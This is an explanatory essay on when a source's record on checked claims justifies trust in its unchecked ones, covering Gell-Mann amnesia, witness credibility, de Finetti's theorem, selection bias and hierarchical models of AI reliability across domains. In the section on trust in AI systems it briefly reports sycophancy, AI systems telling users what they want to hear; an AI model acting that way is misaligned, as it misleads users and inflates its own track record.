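# Exchangeability between checked and unchecked claims, and how selection breaks it

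## Judging unchecked claims by checked ones

People often judge a claim they cannot check by its source's record. If the source was right on most of the claims that someone checked, they infer that it is probably right on most of the rest. Newspaper readers reason this way about reporters, jurors about witnesses, and now users about AI systems. The reasoning is sound only when the checked and unchecked claims are exchangeable, which means, roughly, that how people came to check a claim is unrelated to whether it is true.

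Everyone needs some shortcut of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* borrows examples from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady of things we believe on other people's word. Many of us have never seen a baby born, and most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show the lights in the sky to be huge, distant bodies. In ordinary conversation, we also have little chance to test a speaker's reliability or sincerity before accepting what he says.

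Philosophers disagree about what justifies belief in such conditions. Reductionists hold that the justification comes from sources other than the speaker's word, above all from induction over what the hearer has perceived and remembers. Anti-reductionists hold that the speaker's word provides some justification of its own. The dispute centres on strangers, about whom the hearer knows nothing special. A hearer who knows the speaker's track record is better placed, and faces the narrower question of how far that record supports the speaker's unchecked claims.

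### Claims, checks and accuracy

A claim is one statement or answer by a source, and it is either right or wrong. A single newspaper paragraph may contain a dozen claims. A claim is checked if someone has established, independently of the source, whether it is true. Asking the source whether it is sure is not a check, and neither is finding the same statement in a second newspaper that copied the first. A claim is unchecked if nobody has checked it, whether or not anybody could.

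Some unchecked claims are also uncheckable, meaning that the people who rely on the source cannot check them with the means they have now. Suppose an exporter hires a translator to help with a Japanese contract. The translator mentions that the customs office closes at five. The exporter could check this with one call but doesn't, so the claim is unchecked but checkable. The translator also tells him that clause nine means the same in Japanese as in English. The exporter reads no Japanese and knows nobody who does, so for him this claim is uncheckable, though a competitor with a bilingual clerk could check it in a minute. Whether a claim is uncheckable therefore depends on who is relying on it. It also depends on when, since a forecast of next year's prices becomes checkable once those prices come out.

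Someone who doubts the inference can test it on claims that are merely unchecked by checking a few and seeing whether the old record holds for them. He can't do this with uncheckable claims, and the old record may be most of the evidence he has about them.

Accuracy is the share of a stated set of claims that are right. The set matters because the same translator can have one accuracy on everything he has told the exporter, another on the claims the exporter checked, and another on contracts. If people checked *n* of a source's claims and found *r* of them right, its accuracy on the checked claims is *r*/*n*. The simplest form of the inference treats *r*/*n* as a good estimate of the accuracy on the unchecked claims too, and so as the probability that any one of those claims is right, for someone who knows nothing else about it. This estimate is an extrapolation, however carefully the checked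 claims were counted.

### The newspaper reader

In the best-known everyday example, people fail to draw the inference. The novelist Crichton (2002) described it in a talk about speculation in the media. A reader opens the newspaper to an article on a subject he knows well (physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton). He finds the article full of errors, and sometimes it even reverses cause and effect. Then he turns to the foreign news and reads it as though the paper were more reliable about Palestine than about the subject he knows. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with Gell-Mann, and he admitted that he used the famous name to make the effect sound more important.

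The checked claims are those in the reader's own field, which he knows independently of the newspaper, and the unchecked claims are those on the other pages. Crichton thought that the poor accuracy carries over and that the rest of the paper is almost certainly not worth reading. His talk offers little evidence for this. He had promised his audience "a series of bald assertions" without factual support, and he gave no count of errors in any newspaper and no study of what readers do after they find one. Forgetting what one has just read is a mistake only if errors about physics are evidence about the foreign coverage, and Crichton assumed they are.

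*Gell-Mann checks*, a forum post that takes up his example, argues that one part of a source is a guide to the whole only if the source treats every part in the same way. The post's author had a philosophy teacher who talked sensibly about philosophy but badly misunderstood nuclear power. A philosophy teacher does not claim to know about reactors, so the mistake is weak evidence about his philosophy. It is still some evidence, because a person who lectures confidently on a subject that confuses him may do the same with a difficult passage of Hegel. A newspaper's mistake is stronger evidence about the rest of its reporting, because a newspaper claims to bring the same rigour to every subject.

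Even for a newspaper, some errors matter more than others. The post treats AI as a field that is hard for outsiders to understand, where a reporter new to the subject has to choose between eminent researchers who disagree. Mistakes about AI are therefore weaker evidence against a newspaper's other coverage than mistakes about economics would be. One could add that different people usually write the physics story and the story from Palestine. They may share an editor, a deadline and a habit of not calling back to confirm, and readers of the foreign pages should worry about errors that come from those shared causes.

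### The witness

Crichton compared his effect with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in all") to show that courts draw an inference that newspaper readers forget. But judges have long argued about the maxim. Seventeenth-century English courts treated it as binding, so a witness caught in one falsehood lost all credit. By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could draw the inference but did not have to.

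In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), a case about cargo seized from two Spanish ships, the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a false statement discredits the rest of a witness's testimony depends on the kind of error. When witnesses contradict themselves on immaterial details that anyone might get wrong in good faith, a court has reason to attribute the errors to human fallibility. But if a witness speaks falsely about a fact on which he could hardly have been mistaken, the court must apply the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything").

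Posner (2007) was harsher in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, an asylum case before a federal appeals court. He called the maxim discredited and noted that the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had dismissed it as primitive psychology. Kadia had testified that he was repeatedly arrested and tortured in Cameroon because of his politics. An immigration judge disbelieved him, partly because of discrepancies such as the date of one arrest, which Kadia gave as January 8 in his testimony and January 28 in his written statement. The judge also suspected that Kadia had forged a supporting affidavit, because both it and his statement spelled "diehard" as "die heart". Posner pointed out that this spelling is a common variant in Cameroon. He wrote that witnesses fumble and exaggerate all the time, and that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip were grounds for rejecting a witness's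 whole testimony.

Posner still kept part of the inference. He made an exception for slips that show a witness is a liar or has a completely unreliable memory, and he ordered a new hearing without finding that Kadia had told the truth. Current American practice is also mixed. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western United States, allows jurors to disbelieve everything a witness said if they decide he deliberately lied about something important. They may also accept the part they think true and ignore the rest. In 2013, the same court ruled in *Li v. Holder* that immigration judges could use the maxim, and it upheld a decision to discredit all of an asylum seeker's testimony because her account of religious persecution contained material inconsistencies.

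In effect, the lawyers are separating errors that carry over to other statements from those that don't. A witness's willingness to lie can affect any statement from which he has something to gain, but a wrong date may come from one faded memory and have no bearing on anything else. The model instruction also directs jurors to consider the witness's opportunity to see or hear the things he describes, which can change from one sentence of testimony to the next. For example, a man who stood too far away to recognise a face may still have heard the shot clearly.

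### Trust in AI systems

In the newspaper and witness cases, a bad record counts against a source. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider how a good record could count in a source's favour. They expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they ask how people could make good decisions at that pace. Part of their answer is AI forecasting. An AI system could build a strong track record by making testable predictions and answering hard reasoning questions whose answers people can later verify, as they can in mathematics. The resulting trust, they write, "could even generalise to more controversial and less easily verifiable domains". They also imagine AI advice on policy, ethics and philosophy, where people have no established answers to check it against.

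They make the suggestion in a single hedged sentence. They also note that expert forecasters were still beating the best AI systems at the time, so the record they had in mind did not yet exist. Their wording leaves it unclear whether people would extend their trust in this way or would be right to.

*Beware epistemic collapse*, a forum post written in reply, mostly disputes the prediction. It argues that people would not have time to build track records during such a rapid change. People whose whole worldview is collapsing might also distrust even a system with a perfect record, just as many people now reject overwhelming evidence about the climate. These worries seem reasonable, but they don't bear on whether trust based on a track record is sound, since people can trust a system more or less than its record supports.

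The post's author also doubts that users can judge how truthful an AI system is, which does bear on soundness, and mentions sycophancy, the tendency of current systems to tell users what they want to hear. A user who counts an answer as right because he likes it has not checked it. If enough entries in a record come from such judgments, the record partly measures how agreeable the system is.

Careful tests have a milder version of this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, and that by 2025 the best models outscored people with doctoral training. Experts determined the correct answers by agreement, and more than 74% of the questions have uncontroversial answers, so a model's score on the set is close to its accuracy but not identical to it.

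The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one of the likely pieces, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first run the model over a huge amount of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. They then train it by reward, which means scoring its answers to questions and adjusting the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from another model that imitates such raters, or from an automatic test, such as comparing the answer with the known solution to a mathematical problem. Both stages tend to favour true statements, but neither guarantees them.

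People who use these models face a sharper form of Crichton's situation every day. One program answers questions about tax, medication, Roman history and a fault in the user's own spreadsheet, all in the same assured tone. The user can judge the spreadsheet answer by seeing whether the spreadsheet works afterwards, but lacks the knowledge to judge the medication answer, which is why he asked.

### A record of 300 checks

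Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims, 600 routine and 400 hard. People check 280 of the routine claims and find 266 right. They also check 20 of the hard claims and find 12 right. In total, 278 of the 300 checked claims are right, or 92.7%.

| Kind of claim | Claims made | Checked | Right among the checked | Accuracy on the checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 280 | 266 | 95.0% | 320 |
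| Hard | 400 | 20 | 12 | 60.0% | 380 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 278 | 92.7% | 700 |

The table doesn't determine how many of the other 700 claims are right. All of them could be, or none, and the table would be the same. The plain inference applies the 92.7% rate to them too, which implies that about 649 are right, about 51 are undetected errors, and a user can be roughly 93% confident in any one of the 700.

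The bottom row alone gives no particular reason to object to this. The rows above it show that hard claims make up 20 of the 300 checked claims but 380 of the 700 unchecked ones, and that the source did much worse on the hard claims that people checked. They don't show why people checked so few hard claims, or whether the 20 checked ones resemble the 380 unchecked ones.

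## What exchangeability means and what it permits

Whether the 92.7% carries over to the other 700 claims depends on how a user regards the two groups before he knows which claims are right. In *Bayesian Theory*, Bernardo and Smith (2000) call a set of results exchangeable for a person if the probability he gives to any pattern of right and wrong claims stays the same however the claims are reordered. Because each claim is either right or wrong, this reduces to the definition Lindley (1982) uses in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*. Under that definition, the probability that a particular *r* claims out of *n* are right and the rest wrong depends only on *r* and *n*.

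### Three claims

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and this difference is why a track record is informative. Suppose a user thinks a source is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right 50% of the time. If he knew which, he would treat the claims as independent, each with that chance of being right. A second user is certain that the source is right 70% of the time. Both users give any single claim a 70% chance of being right, but they give different probabilities to sequences of three right or wrong claims.

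| Pattern of three claims | Number of such patterns | Probability of each, type unknown | Probability of each, accuracy known to be 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 0.427 | 0.343 |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 | 0.103 | 0.147 |
| One right, two wrong | 3 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| All wrong | 1 | 0.063 | 0.027 |

Both columns are exchangeable, since right-right-wrong is as likely as wrong-right-right in each, but only the last column is independent. After two right claims, the first user raises his probability that the third is right from 70% to about 81%, because the source is now more likely to be careful. The second user would stay at 70% even after a thousand right claims or a thousand wrong ones. Bernardo and Smith point out that someone who treats results as independent cannot learn about later ones from earlier ones. Anyone who judges a source by its record is therefore not treating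 its claims as independent.

Exchangeability can also fail, for example if the third claim concerns a subject on which the source is less reliable. Right-right-wrong is then more probable than wrong-right-right, so the user can no longer ignore which claim is which.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a proof that every exchangeable opinion about an unending sequence of right and wrong claims has the same structure as the first user's. For any such opinion there is a distribution *Q* over numbers *θ* between 0 and 1 for which

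P(a given pattern with *r* right out of *n*) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ d*Q*(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the pattern if each claim is right with probability *θ*, independently of the others. The integral averages this over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by *Q*. In the example, *Q* puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.5, but it could also spread its weight over the whole range.

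The proof that Bernardo and Smith follow starts with a very long block of *N* claims, of which *R* are right. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the *R* right claims equally probable, so looking at the first *n* claims is like drawing *n* balls without replacement from an urn that holds *R* white balls and *N* − *R* black ones. When *N* is much larger than *n*, putting each ball back would make almost no difference, so the draws behave almost like independent ones, each with probability *R*/*N* of being white. The person doesn't know *R*/*N*, so he averages over its possible values. As *N* grows, that average becomes the integral.

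So *θ* is the share of claims that would turn out right in the long run, and *Q* is the person's opinion about that share. He assumed only that it makes no difference to him which claims are which, yet it follows that he must reason as if the source had one fixed, unknown accuracy.

### The prediction rule

To get a number out of the theorem, the user has to choose *Q*. A convenient family is the Beta distributions, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive numbers *a* and *b*. If *r* of *n* checked claims are right, Bayes' theorem multiplies this density by θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The result is proportional to θʳ⁺ᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ⁺ᵇ⁻¹, which is another Beta distribution, with *r* + *a* in place of *a* and *n* − *r* + *b* in place of *b*. The probability that the next claim is right is the mean of this distribution, and a Beta distribution's mean is its first number divided by the sum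 of the two:

P(next claim right) = (*r* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

The prior therefore has the same effect as counting *a* right claims and *b* wrong ones before checking any. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Costa (2025), in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, works through a case with 7 right out of 10. The uniform prior becomes Beta(8, 4), and the rule gives a probability of 8/12, or 67%, that the next claim is right. For the source with 278 right out of 300, the probability is 279/302, or 92.4%.

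That is slightly below the plain rate of 92.7%. By the same rule, the user should expect about 53 errors among the 700 unchecked claims, with a range of roughly 30 to 80 that reflects both chance and his remaining doubt about *θ*. This range assumes exchangeability, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the checked claims were unrepresentative of the unchecked ones.

As Costa points out, the uniform prior is not the only way to represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a source's accuracy also knows nothing about its odds of being right, and a prior that is flat over accuracy is not flat over the odds. With 300 checks, switching to a common alternative, Beta(½, ½), hardly matters, since it gives 92.5%. But a sceptic who starts from Beta(50, 50), as if he had already seen 50 right claims and 50 wrong ones, would reach 82%.

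Lindley gives an example of a prior that a short run of data should barely change. If the last 20 babies born in a maternity unit were all boys, he would put the probability that the next is a boy at a little over 0.51. If 20 tosses of a thumb tack had all landed point up, he would put the probability of another at nearly 1. He judges both sequences exchangeable, and the counts are identical. His predictions differ because long experience has shown that the share of male births stays near 51%, and he knows of nothing comparable about thumb tacks.

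### Finite sequences

No source makes infinitely many claims, and for a finite set the theorem can fail. Bernardo and Smith give the example of three quantities, exactly one of which is 0, with each equally likely to be the 0. Suppose an editor admits that exactly one of three statements in an article is false but won't say which. The reader treats the statements as exchangeable, each with a 2/3 chance of being right. If he checks one and finds it right, the chance for each of the others falls to 1/2. No mixture over *θ* can produce this drop, because a success either moves weight towards higher values of *θ* or leaves the weights unchanged. Bernardo and Smith also show that nobody could add a fourth claim to these three and keep all four exchangeable.

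Such cases matter less as the set grows. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that the probabilities for the first *k* of *n* exchangeable right-or-wrong results lie within 4*k*/*n* of those given by some mixture of the kind in de Finetti's theorem, where the distance measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities can be. The proof again relies mainly on comparing draws of balls with and without replacement, and Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, trace this connection through the later versions. The bound is useful for ten claims out of a million but too loose to help for 301 out of 1,000.

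The user in the running example doesn't need an infinite sequence of claims. An exchangeable opinion about 1,000 claims is an opinion about how many are right, plus the judgement that, for any given total, every arrangement of right and wrong claims is equally likely. If he finds all totals from 0 to 1,000 equally probable, and 278 of the 300 claims he checked are right, then the probability that any particular unchecked claim is right is exactly 279/302, or about 92.4%. This result depends on treating the 300 checked claims as if they could have been any 300 of the 1,000.

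### Trading a checked claim for an unchecked one

The symmetry must therefore hold between checked and unchecked claims, given everything the user knows before he sees the results, including which claims people checked and how they picked them. Swapping any checked claim with any unchecked one must not change the joint probability of any pattern of right and wrong claims. In particular, the checked claim being right and the unchecked one wrong must be as probable as the reverse.

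It is not enough for the checked claims to be exchangeable among themselves and the unchecked ones among themselves. Bernardo and Smith imagine someone who tosses a metal drawing pin on the odd-numbered throws and a plastic-coated one on the even-numbered throws. Many people would happily shuffle the odd throws, or the even throws, but not the two together. A long run of results from the metal pin gives no direct count for the plastic one. (A user who sorts claims by domain can still learn something across groups, though he needs a richer model than a single *θ*.)

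A random draw makes claims exchangeable even if they are very unlike one another. Suppose the user puts all 1,000 claims, routine and hard, in a hat and numbers them as he draws them, without reading them. Each claim is equally likely to land in any place, so the claim in place 5 is as likely to be right as the claim in place 905. Likewise, the claims in any two places are as likely to both be right as those in any other two, and the same holds for larger groups. If he checks the first 300 and knows the rest only by their places, the prediction rule applies. Once he reads the claim in place 905 and sees that it is hard, he can distinguish it from most of the others, and 92.4% is no longer his probability that it is right.

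The 300 claims in the record are not a random sample. A random sample of 300 would contain about 120 hard claims, give or take 15, but the record contains 20.

Learning how somebody chose the checks can also destroy exchangeability without changing any result. Suppose a firm has made ten claims, and a user considers every number of right claims from 0 to 10 equally probable. He reads a report that three of the ten were checked and all three were right. If an auditor drew the three at random, the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, for each of the other seven. Then he finds out that the firm's press office checked all ten and would publish three right ones whenever it had three to publish. He now learns from the report only that at least three were right. The totals from 3 to 10 remain equally probable and average 6.5, so he should expect 3.5 of the other seven to be right. That is 50%, the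 same probability he gave each claim before he read the report. The published claims are not exchangeable with the unpublished ones, because the press office would publish only claims it had found to be right.

### Which units does the next one resemble?

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) describe inference as passing from a set of observed units to a further unit, with a judgement of exchangeability connecting the two. They give priority to the further unit, which statisticians often neglect while concentrating on the data.

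They show why exchangeability matters by using the same numbers in two scenarios. In the first, 40 patients received a treatment and 40 did not.

| Group | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks better overall but worse for each sex, because doctors gave it mostly to men, who recovered more often anyway. The second story uses the same numbers for plants. Treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. Yet Lindley and Novick advise against the treatment and in favour of the white variety.

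The two cases differ in which earlier units the new one resembles, and the table doesn't show this. A new patient is like the earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, and the choice of treatment won't change the patient's sex. If the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is 40% with treatment and 50% without. A new plant is like the earlier plants of its variety in height as well as yield, because the variety affects how tall it grows. Its chance of a high yield is therefore 50% if it is white and 40% if it is black.

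Sometimes only part of the record applies to a new case. In another of their examples, 40% of the patients who test positive have the disease. A doctor can use that figure for a new patient from the same city. If the patient comes from a city where the disease is rarer, the doctor may still trust the data on how often the test detects the disease, but he needs to know how common the disease is in that city before he can say how likely a patient who tests positive is to have it.

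Lindley goes on to the case where nobody noticed the factor that drove the selection. If the doctors in a trial chose whom to treat by some unrecorded trait that also affects recovery, the treated patients have a different mix of that trait from the people who will take the treatment later. The two groups therefore have different chances of recovery, and he concludes that exchangeability between them is "unavailable". The same problem can arise when people check a source's claims. If they tend to pick claims with an unrecorded feature that makes errors rarer, the accuracy they find doesn't carry over to the claims they left unchecked.

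### A personal judgement or a physical fact

Statisticians have long disagreed about what exchangeability is. De Finetti told the Second Berkeley Symposium that there are two opposite views of probability. One excludes belief and rests conclusions on statistical data or something similarly objective. The other, his own, regards this as hopeless. In his 1974 preface, discussed in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he calls the "objective" definitions of probability "useless per se", though good as auxiliary devices. In his view, exchangeability describes a person's opinion. Lindley and Novick agree that it is a judgement made by the person drawing the inference, not a property of the external world.

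On the other view, the judgement represents a physical fact, either that someone drew the claims at random or that a stable process produced them at a constant rate of error. So assuming exchangeability when no such fact holds is a mistake, even if the person's probabilities are consistent. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne took a similar view in 1972, in a passage quoted in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022). He asked whether it was "practically realistic" to use an exchangeable prior for schools when the records showed that schools differ widely.

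A subjectivist can answer that exchangeable things need not be alike. A hundred schools may differ greatly and still be exchangeable for someone who has only a list of numbers and no idea which school is which. Someone who has read Kempthorne's records knows more and should not judge the schools exchangeable. I find this answer adequate for schools, but it leaves a harder objection unanswered.

Suppose a source gets five claims right and then five wrong. Under exchangeability with a uniform prior, the next claim has a 6/12 probability of being right, the same as if the errors had been scattered, because only the count matters. Most people would expect another error. An objectivist concludes that ignoring the order is sensible only for someone who already believes that the claims are physically independent and right at a fixed rate, which is the kind of belief de Finetti wanted to do without.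 A subjectivist replies that anyone swayed by such a run never judged the claims exchangeable, because they gave some probability to streaks, which their model should have included. That seems right as a matter of consistency, though it requires people to foresee every pattern that might later sway them.

In practice the two sides often ask for the same evidence. R. A. Fisher, who did not share de Finetti's view of probability, required that nobody be able to pick out a subset of the population with a different frequency, and Lindley and Novick treat this as close to exchangeability. A random draw satisfies the objectivist because of how the randomizing device works. It satisfies Lindley and Novick because most people, not only the person who made the draw, will believe the device is unconnected to anything else that matters. In the record of 300, anyone can pick out the hard claims, so neither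 side should accept 92.4% for a claim known to be hard.

They differ when two people disagree and no random draw settles the matter. Lindley accepts that the two people's analyses may then differ and says that only further experiment can bring them together, which does not help with claims that cannot be checked.

### What the theorem leaves open

Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, ask how far judgements of similarity can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". A track record provides data for part of this judgement. A user can compare the accuracy of claims checked early and late, or of routine and hard claims, and stop treating the checked claims as exchangeable if the accuracies differ too much. He can't compare checked claims with unchecked ones in this way, because the unchecked claims have no results.

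Suppose two users study the same 300 checks. One judges all 1,000 claims exchangeable and gives each unchecked claim a 92.4% chance of being right. The other suspects that the checkers mainly checked the kinds of claims the source usually gets right, and gives each unchecked claim a 70% chance. The two can still agree about the checked claims and assign the same probability to the 300 results, in which case the results don't favour either view. De Finetti's theorem shows what follows from judging the claims exchangeable, but it is not a reason for the second user to judge them so.

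## Models in which a source's reliability varies by domain

A user who doubts that a source's claims are all alike can still use its record by sorting the claims by subject, treating those within a subject as exchangeable, and letting results in one subject inform his judgement of other subjects. De Finetti described this weaker judgement in 1938 and called it partial exchangeability. His example, quoted in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), is a pair of coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, he treats the tosses as two unrelated sequences. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin still affect his opinion of the other, but less directly than tosses of that other coin do.

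*Partial Exchangeability and Related Topics* (North, 1991) defines partial exchangeability. Applied here, it means that claims fall into types, and the probability that particular claims are right depends only on how many of each type they include. In the record of 300 checks, the user would treat routine claims as interchangeable with each other, and hard claims as interchangeable with each other, but not routine claims with hard ones.

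De Finetti's theorem has a version for this case, which Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, states for a group of men and a group of women. Put tax and medication in their place. If a source gets *s* of *n* tax claims and *t* of *l* medication claims right, the probability of that exact pattern is

∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ qᵗ(1 − q)ˡ⁻ᵗ d*Q*(p, q),

where *p* and *q* are the source's long-run accuracies on tax and on medication. *Q* is now an opinion about the two accuracies together. If it makes them independent, the tax results have no bearing on medication. If it allows only *p* = *q*, the user is back to full exchangeability. For groups that a person thinks nearly alike, de Finetti suggested a density proportional to e^(−A(p − q)²) with a large *A*, which favours accuracies that lie close together. He regarded this as reasoning by analogy, and *The Problem of Analogical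 Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that the analogy comes from the choice of prior. A user who thinks good tax answers are a sign of good medication answers has to bring that belief with him.

Diaconis and Freedman used "partial exchangeability" in 1980 for a different symmetry, also called Markov exchangeability, under which a result may depend on the one before it, as *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) explains. This kind suits a source that errs in streaks, such as the one that got five claims right and then five wrong. In that run, a wrong claim was followed by another wrong claim four times and never by a right one. With a uniform prior on the chance that a right claim follows a wrong one, the next claim has a 1/6 chance of being right, compared with 1/2 under full exchangeability. De Finetti's kind is the useful one for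 comparing subjects.

### Domains that share a distribution

A hierarchical model needs only two numbers to specify a prior over the accuracies of twenty domains, which would be impractical to write down for every combination. Each claim in domain *j* is right with the same probability θⱼ, independently of the others. The accuracies θⱼ are drawn from one Beta distribution with mean *m* and concentration *k* (in the earlier notation, *a* = *mk* and *b* = (1 − *m*)*k*). The mean is the accuracy of a typical domain. The concentration measures how alike the domains are, since the standard deviation of their accuracies is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*k* + 1)), which shrinks as *k* grows.

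If *r* of *n* checked claims in a domain are right, the updating rule for Beta distributions gives the estimate

(*r* + *mk*) / (*n* + *k*).

The other domains therefore count as *k* extra checks in this one, of which *mk* came out right. With *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, three domains with different numbers of checks get these estimates:

| Checks in the domain | Right | Plain rate | Estimate | Standard deviation |
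|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 86.7% | 6 points |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 83.3% | 10 points |
| 0 | 0 | none | 80.0% | 12 points |

The estimate is a weighted average of *m* and the domain's own rate, which gets weight *n*/(*n* + *k*). That weight is two thirds after 20 checks and one sixth after two, so a perfect record of two moves the estimate only a sixth of the way from *m* to 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling. *PEBS* (2026) applies a more general form of it to annotators whose ratings go into training language models. It gives an annotator's own estimate the weight τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the variance between annotators and *V* is the sampling variance of that estimate. Putting the average variances from the Beta model into this formula gives *n*/(*n* + *k*) again.

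As checks in a domain accumulate, the other domains affect its estimate less, and in the limit not at all. Until then, a user who pools should expect his estimates to be at least as close to the truth as those based on each domain's record alone, though how far he can rely on this depends on how accurate *m* and *k* are.

### Estimating *m* and *k*

Both numbers have to come from domains that people have checked. The mean is roughly the average accuracy across those domains. To estimate *k*, the user asks how much more the accuracies differ than chance alone would make them. For given values of *m* and *k*, the probability of *r* right out of *n* in one domain is

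C(*n*, *r*) · B(*r* + *mk*, *n* − *r* + (1 − *m*)*k*) / B(*mk*, (1 − *m*)*k*),

where C counts the possible arrangements and B is the Beta function. He multiplies this across the domains and picks the pair that makes the product largest, or else puts a prior on *m* and *k* and averages over them.

Suppose people have checked 20 claims in each of five domains and found 19, 18, 16, 15 and 12 of them right, an average of 80%. The next table shows how probable those five results are for different values of *k*, with *m* fixed at 0.8.

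| *k* | Probability of the results, relative to *k* = 30 | Estimate for the domain with 12 right | Standard deviation for an unchecked domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 62.6% | 20 points |
| 10 | 0.86 | 66.7% | 12 points |
| 30 | 1.00 | 72.0% | 7 points |
| Infinite (all domains equally accurate) | 0.53 | 80.0% | 0 points |

Although the rates range from 60% to 95%, they are only weak evidence that the domains differ. The results are about half as probable if every domain has the same accuracy as they are under *k* = 30, the best-fitting value in the table. After a hundred checks, the user still can't tell whether the uncertainty about a sixth domain is 20 points or none. More checks in the same five domains would help only up to a point, because even five perfectly measured accuracies are only five draws from the distribution he wants to know. If there were fifty domains with results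 in the same proportions, those results would be about 550 times less probable under equal accuracy than under *k* = 30. With only a few domains, he should average over many values of *k* rather than rely on the best-fitting one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners, also had only five tasks. Its analysts fitted one model that pooled the tasks and another that kept them separate, then chose the pooled one by cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts results left out of the fitting. Cross-validation is a good way to decide whether to pool, but it can only score predictions about tasks that have results.

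### A domain with no checks

For a domain that nobody has checked, the model with *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 10 still estimates the source's accuracy at 80%, with about a 7% chance that it is below 60%. Errors within the domain also tend to cluster, which makes both perfect and very bad batches of claims more likely. If the user relies on ten claims from the domain, the chance that all ten are right is 21%, compared with 11% for ten independent claims at a known accuracy of 80%.

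These figures depend on the user judging the domains themselves exchangeable, so that the unchecked domain is one more draw from the same distribution. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives an example where this judgement fails. If several hospitals give cancer patients the same treatment, a statistician may see no reason to expect better results from one than from another. But if each hospital gives a different dose, the hospital labels carry information, and the model should make hospitals with similar doses resemble each other.

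Domains without checks often have labels of that sort. A user can check train times and spreadsheet formulas himself but not drug interactions, and whatever stops him may also make the source's job harder. If the source averages 80% across checkable domains and 60% across the others, the user can't detect that gap from results in the checkable ones. The standard deviation of 12 points covers only variation among domains like those checked. In that case, selection breaks exchangeability between checked and unchecked domains, as it did between checked and unchecked claims.

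One response is to let *m* depend on a recorded feature of the domain, such as how much specialist training its questions demand. The unchecked domain then has to be exchangeable with the others only after allowing for that feature. This works well when the unchecked domain's level of specialisation falls within the range of the checked domains. If it is more specialised than all of them, the user is extrapolating beyond the data.

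Even when the domains are exchangeable, the results depend on how finely the user divides them, and the estimate for tax is biased if people check only the easy tax claims.

### Four benchmarks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built a model of this kind for language models. They grouped four benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, into two domains, coding and reasoning. The benchmarks within a domain share a mean and a concentration. The two domains share nothing. The researchers ran four models that were in use in 2025, starting a fresh session for each task so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, and found these accuracies:

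| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 (data-science Python) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on short passages) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H (multiple-choice school reading tests) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The domain mattered far more than the model. A user who assumed that each model would score as well on coding as on reading would have overestimated its coding score by more than 30 points for every model except GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o was far better at BoolQ than at Python. Treating the domains as separate was sensible here. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend this as a general rule, arguing that coding and law draw on distinct skills, so failures in one are little evidence about the other. A user who accepts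 this can't estimate reliability in law from checked code, however much he has, and is left with his prior.

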